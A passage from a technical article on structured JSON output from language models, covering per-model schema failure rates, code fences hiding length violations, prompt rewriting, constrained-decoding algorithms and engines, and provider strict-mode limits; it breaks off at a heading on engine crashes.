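| Other parsing error | 1 | 0.1% | an empty reply |

The overlong answer, the street address and the empty reply come from Verma's data, and the other examples illustrate the rules. The address came from a GPT-5.6 model that had to name an entity known by its street number. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but neither the prompt nor the schema included a rule for renaming such an entity. The empty reply came from Claude Sonnet 5, which used all 4,096 of its allowed output tokens, probably before writing any visible text.

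Verma compared the classifier with human labels twice. During development, Verma labelled 144 failures by hand and agreed with the classifier on 140, or 97.2 percent. This test was not independent, because the screen showed the classifier's label and Verma asked an AI assistant to help interpret some outputs. In a second round, with a protocol fixed in advance, the classifier's label hidden and no AI help, agreement on 100 new failures was 69.0 percent.

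Most of the gap between the two figures comes from length violations. Verma agreed with the classifier on 34 of 40 fenced replies but only 12 of 30 length violations. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm by eye that a text was too long, although the validator had counted its characters. A program counts characters more reliably than a person, so these disagreements are weak evidence that the classifier was wrong. The remaining doubt is about the categories themselves, because the same person defined them, wrote the classifier and supplied all the labels.

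### From 3.5 to 66.1 percent

The failure rates differ widely between models. These are the results with the original schema:

| Model | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Most common failure, with its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 878 | 66.1% | code fence, 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 67 | 21.4% | code fence, 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 40 | 16.0% | schema returned, 72.5% |
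| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 28 | 15.7% | length, 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 33 | 13.6% | pattern, 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 14 | 5.3% | pattern, 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 13 | 4.9% | length, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 11 | 4.1% | pattern, 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 9 | 3.5% | pattern, 88.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the shares in the failure table above mostly describe that one model. The failure rate over all attempts is 28.2 percent, or 9.3 percent without Claude Haiku 4.5. The profiles of the best models are based on about a dozen failures each.

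These rates also include retries, which make up a larger share of the data for models that fail often. On first attempts, 75.7 percent of replies passed, or 90.5 percent excluding Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most of the remaining runs succeeded after retries. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three steps, and seven of the nine models finished every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 142 of 166, but needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, about three times the minimum. A developer who looked only at its 86 percent completion rate could miss the extra calls.

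Newer models did not always follow the format better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never put its object in a code fence in 502 attempts, while the later Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 41 of 313. GPT-4o returned the schema instead of an answer in 29 of its 70 first attempts at the last step, but in none of its first attempts at the other two steps. The GPT-5.6 models never returned the schema instead of an answer.

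### What the fences concealed

The classifier checks for a fence first, so the fence category doesn't show whether the object inside is valid. Verma removed the fence from all 681 replies and validated the contents. Of these, 327 (48.0 percent) passed. Of the 354 that failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a required field. This brings the total number of length violations to 590, more than twice the number in the table of failures.

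The fence was the only fault in 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 fenced objects, but in only 290 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640. Haiku's share varied widely by step. On first attempts, removing the fence would have made valid 144 of the 166 replies that listed entities, but only 21 of the 166 that gathered facts, the step with the most free text.

These hidden violations can make a prompt change look worse than it is. Verma tested two other prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the HotpotQA questions. One warned in capital letters that the reply must start with an opening brace, and the other showed a correct and an incorrect example. Fences appeared in 49.0 percent of attempts with the original prompt, 33.9 percent with the warning and 25.0 percent with the examples. But recorded length failures rose from 14.4 percent with the original prompt to 22.7 percent with the examples, which could make it seem that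 the model had begun to write longer text.

The examples probably did not make overlong fields more common. Including violations hidden in fences, the rate of length violations was 37.8 percent with the original prompt and 36.9 percent with the examples. The validator caught more of the overlong fields with the examples because fewer fences were in the way. The experiment cannot show which prompt is best, because Verma ran the two alternatives later, in much smaller numbers and without matching the questions.

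### How Claude Haiku 4.5 spent its retries

The same concealment wasted retries. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a step 475 times, and all 475 first attempts failed because of a fence. Verma reports the first two attempts and the final outcome, and the totals fix the numbers in between:

| Attempt | Replies | Passed | Failed with a fence | Failed without a fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
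| Second | 475 | 240 | 165 | 70 |
| Third | 235 | 91 | 0 | 144 |
| Fourth | 144 | 120 | 0 | 24 |

From the third attempt on, every failure was a length violation. The last 24 of these ended their runs, 23 of them in the step that gathers facts. In all 24 runs, the same field was too long in every reply, starting with the first. But the first error message mentioned only invalid JSON, because the parser had stopped at the backticks.

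In 23 of the 24 cases, the second reply also had a fence, so the model received another parsing error. The schema in the prompt had included the length limit from the start, but the model did not receive a length error until after its third attempt, when it had one attempt left.

Verma suggests, but did not test, removing the fence before composing the error message, so that the model is told about the length limit straight away. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the data. The table offers some support for the idea. Before the fourth attempt, every remaining step had received a length error at least once, and 120 of 144 passed, compared with 91 of 235 on the third. Part of that gain could come from having another try, since no group retried without an error message. Clear messages also don't always help, as GPT-4o mini's only incomplete run ended with three failures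 on the same identifier rule, although each error message included the required pattern.

### The schema accounts for some of the failures

Some failures depend as much on the schema as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 28 failures, 18 of them for exceeding a length limit, mostly by a little. Eight coverage notes had 251 to 315 characters against a limit of 250, and nine answers had 417 to 500 against a limit of 400. The other was a 480-character fact.

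Verma then raised the limits to 1,000 characters for the note, 1,200 for the answer and 800 for a fact, and validated the same 178 stored replies again. All 18 length failures now passed, which cut the failure rate from 15.7 to 5.6 percent. New replies written under the relaxed schema failed 7.4 percent of the time, mostly on the identifier pattern. If a database column holds only 250 characters, raising the schema's limit just moves the error from validation to the database write.

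The label "pattern mismatch" can mislead because the identifier pattern limits both the permitted characters and the length. An identifier of 35 characters is too long, but it counts as a pattern mismatch, and a developer who sees many of these might respond by allowing more kinds of characters. Verma made this second change for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Failures from identifiers that started with a digit fell from four to none, but overlong identifiers still failed, four before the change and ten after. The counts are too small to compare rates, but a separate length rule would have reported the two faults under different names.

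The type of failure also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at similar rates on HotpotQA (21.6 percent) and FinanceBench (21.1 percent), but for different reasons. Fences accounted for 81.4 percent of its failures on HotpotQA. On FinanceBench, length accounted for 41.7 percent, patterns for 33.3 percent and fences for 25.0 percent. A developer who tested on one dataset and deployed on the other would have predicted the failure rate closely but not the most common type of failure.

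### Why similar rates need different fixes

GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed 13.6, 15.7 and 16.0 percent of the time, which is too close to rank them. Stripping fences from the stored replies cuts Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 21.4 to 9.6 percent, but it doesn't help these three models because none of them produced a fence.

Each model needs a different remedy. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures disappear with higher length limits. GPT-4o mini mostly gets identifiers wrong, which a developer could address with clearer naming rules or by having code create the identifiers from the names. GPT-4o returns the schema, so a sensible first step would be to show it a filled-in object alongside the schema. Of these remedies, Verma tested only the higher limits. Developers can't tell which remedy to use from a log that records each failure only as "invalid".

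### Small models and a prompt that rewrites itself

Changing the prompt can be enough if the original one left something out. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave mathematics problems to three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and to GPT-4o for comparison. A reply counted as usable if it was valid JSON with the fields `reasoning` and `answer` and the answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the results were:

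| Model | Correct answers, no format request | Usable, no format request | Usable, simple JSON prompt | Usable, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 0% | 44.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.1% | 0% | 74.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% |

The zeros in the third column are unsurprising because the models in that condition received no instruction about format and so had no reason to write JSON. The simple prompt is a fairer test. It specified a JSON object with the two keys but did not mention code fences. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o wrapped every object in a code fence, so every reply failed.

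The remedy was AloLab, a program that rewrites the system prompt by trial and error. The target model first answers a batch of problems, and ordinary code checks each reply for validity and correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for recurring faults and writes a new prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the prompt that scored best on a separate set of problems. Five runs for one model and one problem set took 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model and 30 calls to Claude. Using the finished prompt requires no extra calls.

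For Gemma 2, the decisive change to the prompt was an explicit ban on code fences. When Galeone and colleagues used a lenient parser to recover the answers from the replies to the simple prompt, 88.4 percent of Gemma 2's answers and 95.7 percent of GPT-4o's were correct, slightly more than with the optimised prompts. A few lines of code to remove the fence should therefore have worked about as well and taken far less effort than optimising the prompts.

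AloLab was more useful on MATH, a set of harder problems whose answers contain fractions and roots. The simple prompt suggested LaTeX, a notation for formulas with many backslashes. Inside a JSON string, `\sqrt` makes the object invalid because JSON has no escape sequence `\s`. With a command such as `\times`, the parser reads `\t` as a tab, so the object parses but the formula is wrong.

For Llama, AloLab dropped LaTeX and asked for plain text such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`, which left no backslashes to escape. The share of valid objects rose from 47.4 to 77.9 percent, and the share of usable replies rose from 8.5 to 39.0 percent. For Qwen, two of the five runs ended with prompts that led the model to double its backslashes. The answer checker could not read these, and almost no reply counted as usable.

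The result also depends on the model that writes the prompts. When Galeone and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku as the prompt writer, Llama's average on GSM8K fell from 84.2 to 61.0 percent, and three of five runs stayed below 50 percent. They also tried constrained decoding on GSM8K, with and without a task prompt. Between 15 and 52 percent of the replies were usable, and decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting. But those runs had no written format instructions, so they do not show how well a grammar and a good prompt work together.

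### Instructions against default formats

In the study whose prompt did not mention code fences, GPT-4o put them around every object. It used none in Verma's study, where the prompt banned them. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same ban and still fenced all 475 of its first attempts, so the ban seems to be enough for only some models.

Models seem to add a fence by default. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to write Markdown documents. When the prompt left open whether to fence the whole document, the models did so in 37 percent of their replies. This outer fence causes the README problem from the previous section whenever the document contains a fenced example.

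In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten models can depart from their default formats. They first recorded how each model formats an answer when nobody specifies a format. They then gave it instructions with three formatting rules each and examined the rules that conflicted with its recorded format, such as a ban on bullet points for a model that had used them. A model succeeded on such a rule if it followed the rule in every version of the instructions that contained it.

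Kimi K3 scored highest, with 80.2 percent on single rules and 50.0 percent on sets of three, compared with 46.4 percent on sets of three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates will be higher in ordinary use, because Gao and colleagues had removed the easiest instructions and the rules concern headings, lists and similar features more than JSON. The drop from one rule to three is still a reason to give a model few format instructions.

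### Results for other models and simpler schemas

Prompting alone often works well when the schema is less restrictive. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. On 5,000 texts from HotpotQA, GPT-5.4 followed the schema almost every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.4 percent and Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.1 percent. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B scored lowest, at 85.8 percent. In Verma's study, which also used HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 84.3 percent of attempts. Verma's tight length limits and identifier pattern probably explain much of the gap, since they caused 25 of the model's 28 failures.

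Longer inputs were harder for many models. On 115 meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 fell to 86.9 percent, Gemini 3 Flash to 77.3 and GPT-OSS-20B to 53.9, but Qwen3-30B stayed at 99.1. Singh and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some objects short.

Models rarely break the simplest schemas. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used a language model as a judge that returned its verdict in a JSON object with three fields. Over 486,620 calls, the object was valid 99.99 percent of the time for open-ended questions and 100.0 percent for multiple choice. By contrast, models in the small pilot for the *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) had to select items by their identifiers, and only 48 of 70 replies parsed without changes. Another 16 had a complete object surrounded by prose. Two replies contained readable JSON but named items that did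 not exist, `S207` and `S146`.

*MultiVerse* (2026) tested models, including GPT-6 Astra, on agent tasks and found that instructions about what to say and how to format it were still among those they broke most often. In tasks that tested instructions, 30.6 percent of failed attempts reached the right final state and gave an acceptable reply but violated an instruction along the way. These figures combine wording, format and procedure, so they do not give a rate for broken JSON.

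Several recent models had no JSON failures when the request included a strict schema. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested eleven systems on 128 office tasks and counted replies that broke the required JSON format. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models had none, Kimi K3 had 13, and a system built on GLM-5.2 had 24. In 23 of those 24, prose surrounded a valid JSON object, so a more lenient extractor would have recovered most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had fenced 41 replies for Verma. The tasks and harness were different, but the contrast suggests that the model adds fences only when the format is requested through the prompt alone, and that a developer can avoid them by passing the schema to the provider.

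## Constrained decoding: enforcing a schema while the text is generated

Constrained decoding enforces a schema without changing the model. At each step, a separate program, usually called a grammar engine, works out which tokens could still lead to a reply that fits the schema, and the sampler chooses only from those. For example, the model cannot open its reply with a code fence, because the sampler cannot choose a backtick. How much this guarantees depends on how completely the engine translates the schema and on whether the reply reaches its end.

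### The masking algorithm

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building every text that the schema permits.
2. The engine sets up a parser state, which records how far the reply has progressed through the grammar.
3. From the parser state, the engine computes a mask, with a 1 for every token that could come next and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.
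4. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the serving software multiplies them by the mask, so that blocked tokens drop to zero.
5. The software renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
6. The sampler picks one of the allowed tokens.
7. The engine advances the parser state over the characters of that token, and the process repeats from step 3. Once the object is complete, the mask allows only the token that ends the reply.

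If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ and $m_i$ is the token's entry in the mask, the new probability is

$$q_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

The denominator is the feasible mass, the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to the allowed tokens. Engines usually reach the same result by setting the logits of blocked tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) notes that this preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens, so a token that was three times as likely as another before masking still is afterwards.

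The grammar in step 1 can describe JSON in general, which guarantees only that the reply parses, or it can be built from the schema, which also fixes the fields and their types. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared both with unconstrained decoding on 100 JSON tasks. For every model tested, the schema grammar did significantly better than the general one, which did better than no constraint.

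### A worked example

Suppose a tool takes a single field, `op`, with two permitted values:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"op": {"enum": ["read", "edit"]}},
  "required": ["op"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Leaving aside optional spaces, the schema permits exactly two texts, `{"op":"read"}` and `{"op":"edit"}`. The model's vocabulary has eight text tokens and a ninth token that ends the reply. The text tokens are `Sure`, `{`, `"op"`, `:`, `"read`, `"edit`, `"delete` and `"}`. With illustrative probabilities, one reply could go like this:

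| Step | Text so far | Allowed tokens | Feasible mass | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | `{` | 0.30 | `{` |
| 2 | `{` | `"op"` | 0.90 | `"op"` |
| 3 | `{"op"` | `:` | 0.99 | `:` |
| 4 | `{"op":` | `"read`, `"edit` | 0.40 | `"edit` |
| 5 | `{"op":"edit` | `"}` | 0.95 | `"}` |
| 6 | `{"op":"edit"}` | end of reply | 0.98 | end of reply |

In step 1, the model gives most of its probability to `Sure`. The mask removes that token, and the probability of `{` rises from 30 to 100 percent.

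Step 4 is the only one with a real choice. Say the model gives `"delete` a probability of 0.55, `"edit` 0.30, `"read` 0.10 and all other tokens a total of 0.05. The mask keeps only `"edit` and `"read`, and dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75 and 0.25. If the user had asked for a deletion, the resulting call would satisfy the schema but do the wrong thing, a kind of error that *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) calls a semantic gap.

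The token in step 5 spans two grammar rules because its quotation mark ends the string and its brace ends the object. This vocabulary has no separate token for either character, so an engine that allowed only tokens within a single rule would have no token to allow and could not finish the object.

Assuming the last two rows are the same for `read`, the unconstrained model had about a 10 percent chance of writing one of the two permitted texts, which is the product of the six feasible masses. The mask raises this to 100 percent, but in two of the six steps it takes more than half of the probability away from the model's preferred token.

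### Finite-state machines and Outlines

A finite-state machine is enough for a schema this small. It has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each character. The two permitted texts need 17 states, because they share their first seven characters and their last two.

The engine must allow a token only if the machine can still reach a complete text after reading it. States from which this is possible are called live. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the allowed tokens in state $q$ as

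$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in V : \delta^*(q, w) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $\delta^*(q, w)$ is the state the machine reaches after reading all the characters of token $w$, and $Q_{\text{live}}$ is the set of live states. After `{"op":`, the token `"delete` fails at its second character, because no permitted value starts with `d`.

Checking every token at every step is slow, since a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, moved this work ahead of generation. Their open-source library, Outlines, turns a regular expression (a pattern such as "19 followed by two digits") into a finite-state machine. It then tests every token from every state where the token could begin and indexes the results. During generation, the engine looks up the current state to find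 the allowed tokens. The average lookup time no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary.

They illustrate the index with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the machine allows everything except `A`. If the model picks `.2`, the number already has a decimal point, so only `42` and `1` can follow. If it picks `1`, a digit or a decimal point can still follow, so the mask doesn't change.

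Another of their examples shows that an answer can match the pattern and still be wrong. They asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it began an invented biography with a birth "in about 1895". With a pattern that allowed only years from 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Nested data and pushdown automata

JSON data can nest to any depth. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. OpenAI gave this as the reason for basing Structured Outputs on context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. Its example was a schema for user interfaces in which every element can contain more elements of the same kind.

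Such grammars need a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. In XGrammar, each grammar rule has its own small machine. When the engine reaches a string in the rule for an object, it saves its place on the stack and starts the string's machine. When the string ends, the engine takes that place off the stack and continues with the object.

The stack makes masks harder to precompute, because it can grow without limit and nobody can prepare a mask for every possible stack. The difficult tokens are those that cross grammar boundaries. Tokenizers build their vocabularies from common character sequences without regard to grammar, so frequent runs of punctuation can become single tokens. Willard and Louf give a Python example in which `def foo(): pass` could reach the engine with `oo(` as one token, covering the end of the function's name and the start of its argument list.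 Some tokens end partway through the bytes of a single character, which is why XGrammar works on bytes.

When a token runs past the end of the current grammar rule, whether it is allowed depends on what surrounds that rule. For example, in the unfinished texts `{"path": "a.py` and `{"paths": ["a.py`, the engine is at the same point in the rule for strings. The token `"}` could complete the first text, but in the second a list is still open, so the brace would be an error. A token such as `_old` is allowed in both because it stays inside the string.

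Dong and colleagues built XGrammar around this difference. The engine needs only the top of the stack to check tokens that stay within the current rule or enter a rule nested inside it, so it can check them in advance and store the results. Only tokens that run past the end of the current rule must be checked against the whole stack during generation. With the Llama 3.1 vocabulary and a JSON grammar, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed this check.

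The engine can rule out most of those in advance too, by working out which characters can follow a rule anywhere in the grammar. For example, a quotation mark that ends a string can be followed by a comma or a closing bracket, but never by a letter. This left 120 tokens to check during generation. To keep the stored masks small, the engine lists only the blocked tokens where nearly every token is allowed, as inside a string, and only the allowed tokens where nearly every token is blocked. For the same vocabulary and grammar, this reduced the cache from 160 to 0.46 megabytes. The engine also runs on the CPU while the model is computing on the GPU, which keeps much of the remaining work from slowing generation.

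### What the mask costs in time

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, timed several engines with Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. These are their medians for function-call schemas:

| Engine | Compiling the schema | Each token after the first |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 15.4 ms |
| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 6.4 ms |
| llama.cpp's grammar module | 0.05 s | 30.0 ms |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 30.3 ms |

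Two engines roughly doubled the time per token, but Guidance more than halved it. When only one continuation is possible, Guidance writes it without running the model. In the worked example, five of the six steps have only one allowed token, so an engine with this shortcut would run the model only once. The saving is smaller for long free-text fields, such as source code, where almost every token is allowed.

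### Structural tags: free text until a trigger

If a grammar for one JSON object constrains an agent's whole reply, the model cannot write reasoning or prose around the object. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that the model also cannot generate the tag that opens a tool call.

Developers set up XGrammar-2's switch between free text and constrained calls with structural tags, which describe in JSON where each applies. For the file-editing tool, a structural tag could look like this, with the schema itself left out:

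```json
{
  "type": "triggered_tags",
  "triggers": ["<function="],
  "tags": [{
    "type": "tag",
    "begin": "<function=edit_file>",
    "content": {"type": "json_schema", "json_schema": {}},
    "end": "</function>"
  }]
}
```

Once the model writes the trigger `<function=`, it must complete one of the listed opening tags, so it can't call an unlisted function. It must then write an object that fits the schema, followed by the closing tag.

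Developers can combine such pieces. In MLC's description of a DeepSeek V4 reply, a `sequence` puts a reasoning section before a section with text and tool calls. The reasoning section accepts any text up to its end marker, and an `excludes` list keeps the reasoning markers out of the second section. A `style` setting applies an ordinary JSON Schema to arguments that the model writes in DeepSeek's own tag notation, so the developer doesn't have to describe that notation.

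The engine detects triggers by running the free text through an Aho-Corasick automaton, which searches for many strings at once without going back over earlier characters. Ordinary grammar notation can express the same thing, but clumsily, because it has to state every way text can fail to be a tag. In MLC's paper, compiling 100 tags took 15.5 seconds in ordinary notation and 2.0 seconds with the dedicated construct.

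The constraint starts only if the model writes the trigger exactly. If it writes `<func=edit_file>` instead, the engine treats the text as prose and does not constrain it. The promise of valid arguments in MLC's paper therefore applies "whenever a tool call is produced".

According to MLC's own figures from a public function-calling benchmark, XGrammar-2 raised the share of calls that fit the schema to 100 percent for four Llama models. Without it, the shares were 22 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model, 41 percent for 3 billion, 67 percent for 8 billion and 52 percent for 70 billion. The share of correct calls also rose, but even the largest model reached only 86 percent.

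### Compiling hundreds of tools

An agent can have hundreds of tools, and the set may change between requests. MLC simulated this by drawing 100 tools at random for each request from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse the complete grammar of an earlier one, but 79.9 percent of the smaller structures inside the grammars had occurred before. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for these structures, such as a plain string field, and shares them between grammars.

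MLC also measured how much each improvement contributed, using the schemas from JSONSchemaBench:

| Version of the engine | Preprocessing | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 4,960 ms | 45.5 µs |
| Computes masks only when a state comes up | 612 ms | 722.5 µs |
| Also shares masks between grammars | 535 ms | 333.8 µs |
| Also compresses repetition | 5.37 ms | 126.5 µs |

The drop from 534 to 5.37 milliseconds in MLC's announcement is the last step in this table. It comes from a change in how the engine handles limits such as "at most 1,000,000 items". A simple engine creates a new set of states for each possible item, while XGrammar-2 keeps a counter, so the size of the limit hardly matters. According to the paper, the large gains come from a minority of schemas, so a developer with a few simple tools is unlikely to see a hundredfold speed-up.

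The final version takes almost three times as long per mask as the basic one. The trade is worthwhile because its 126 microseconds per mask is less than 1 percent of the 15 milliseconds that Llama 3.1 8B needed per token in tests by Geng and colleagues. In a serving test with small models, MLC found that constraints made requests take at most 6 percent longer. Compilation is over six times faster than in earlier engines, according to the paper's summary, and up to 80 times faster than in the first XGrammar, according to the announcement.

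### Schemas that engines reject or enforce only in part

An engine can guarantee only the rules that its grammar contains, and JSON Schema has many features that are hard to translate. Geng and colleagues tested six frameworks on about 10,000 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, function-call data and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. They counted a schema as covered if the framework accepted it and the resulting output passed a separate validator. The open-source engines all ran the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 40 seconds to compile and another 40 to generate. Coverage in percent was:

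| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 89 | 86 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 59 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 29 | 52 | 12 | – |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 3 | 28 | 9 | – |
| Kubernetes | 56 | 91 | 76 | 57 | 7 | 21 | – |

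A dash means that Gemini supported less than 1 percent of the set. The OpenAI and Gemini columns are not directly comparable with the others because these two services ran their own models.

Every framework did well on function calls, the kind of schema that agents use most. Coverage fell sharply on larger schemas, for reasons that differed by framework. Outlines accepted 47 percent of the largest GitHub schemas in the table but ran out of time on most of them, so its coverage was lower than the unconstrained model's. XGrammar accepted only 12 percent of the Kubernetes schemas. OpenAI rejected most schemas outside the function-call set, but when it accepted one, 92 to 100 percent of the outputs were valid. A rejected schema is the easier failure for a developer to handle, because the error appears during setup rather than in the middle of a run.

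An engine that accepts a schema but ignores part of it is harder to notice than one that fails to compile it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features with valid and invalid examples. XGrammar had compile errors in only 3 categories but let through at least one invalid example in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories and let through invalid examples in only one. When an engine ignores a rule, the model may still follow it and produce a valid reply, but the engine no longer guarantees this.

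These results don't contradict MLC's 100 percent, which comes from simpler function-call schemas and a later engine. They are also dated, because Geng and colleagues published them in January 2025 and Google has since announced wider support for JSON Schema in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Guidance scored best on most measures, and the benchmark's code is hosted under the Guidance project's account, so independent tests of the current versions would be useful.

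### Strict mode and its current limits

Customers of closed models depend on the subset of JSON Schema that their provider supports. Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that the name of a tool with `strict: true` is always valid and that its arguments follow the schema. Without the setting, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers might receive `"two"` or `"2"`. Anthropic's ready-made tools for operating a computer or a browser do not accept the setting.

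OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* currently list these limits:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values, 120,000 characters of names and fixed values | 20 strict tools per request, 180 seconds to compile |
| Optional fields | none, but a field can allow null | 24 per request |
| Fields with several possible types | allowed, except at the top level | 16 per request |
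| Schemas that refer to themselves | yes | no |
| Number ranges | yes | no |
| List lengths | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| String lengths | not among the listed constraints | no |
| Fields not named in the schema | no | no |

Optional fields enlarge the grammar quickly because each can be present or absent. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, and Anthropic warns that each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. A request can stay within every listed limit and still fail, because Anthropic also has internal limits on the size of the compiled grammar. It advises developers to make fields required where possible and to reserve strict mode for tools where a bad call would do real harm.

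The lack of support for string length limits matters for schemas like Verma's, where overlong fields were common and code fences hid many of them. Anthropic's strict mode would have removed the fences but not enforced the limits. Sending a schema directly with a `maxLength` rule causes an error. Most of Anthropic's software libraries instead move the rule into the field's description, as a hint to the model, before sending the schema. Some then validate the finished reply against the original schema, which checks the length only after the text is generated.

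Other providers document their limits less precisely or enforce schemas less strictly. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that Google's documentation warns that Gemini may reject "very large or deeply nested schemas" but gives no thresholds. The developer had to find the limits by trial and error, with a schema that worked elsewhere. Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists a maximum of 64 keys and notes that its services do not enforce constraints such as `maxLength`.

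Even supported features can behave unexpectedly. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so a schema that permits `Conversation topic 3` can produce `Conversation Topic 3` without an error. Code that checks for an exact match will reject the reply, and Anthropic recommends ignoring case. The model also writes required fields before optional ones, so a required `answer` will come before an optional `reason` even if the schema lists `reason` first.

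Changing tools during a run can also cause delays. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but the grammar must be recompiled if the schema's structure changes, or if the set of tools changes in an application that uses both JSON replies and tools. Editing only names or descriptions doesn't require recompiling. An agent that loads new tools at every step may therefore wait for compilation repeatedly, rather than once as it would with a fixed set.

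### Rules outside the schema

Some rules depend on facts or calculations that a schema can't refer to. Anthropic's documentation includes an invoice with two widgets at $150 each and a setup fee of $200, for a total of $500. The schema requires the prices and the total to be numbers, but it would accept a total of $600, because JSON Schema can't require one number to be the sum of others. It also can't require one date to follow another or an identifier to exist in a database, so the harness has to check all these rules itself.

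A strict schema can also force the model to give an answer when the input doesn't contain one. If a user sends a poem to a program that extracts invoice data, the grammar still requires an invoice number and a total, and the model may invent them. OpenAI warns of this and suggests telling the model to return empty values when the input does not fit. The schema has to permit those values, for example by allowing null, or the mask will block them.

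### Token limits and refusals

The mask ensures that the text so far can still become a valid object, but not that the model will complete it. If the worked example had a limit of four tokens, the reply would stop at `{"op":"edit`, which does not parse even though the mask allowed every token. The risk is greatest for long strings, such as a whole source file, because almost every token is allowed inside a string and the grammar does not force the model to close it.

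When a reply is cut off at the token limit, Anthropic reports the stop reason `max_tokens` and OpenAI reports the finish reason `length`, both in a field separate from the text. A harness should read this field before it parses the reply. Otherwise it will record a truncated object as a format error and perhaps retry with the same limit instead of a higher one.

Under OpenAI's older JSON mode, a model may produce spaces until it reaches the token limit if the prompt does not ask for JSON. JSON permits spaces between its elements, so a grammar for JSON does not block them. OpenAI's interface now returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

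A refusal also overrides the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic returns a success status and charges for the tokens, but the stop reason is `refusal` and the text may not match the schema. The schema itself can cause a refusal. Anthropic now warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead Claude to refuse, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI had recommended a separate field for reasoning steps to improve the final answer. A schema that works well with one provider may therefore need changes for another.

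### Engine crashes and hangs

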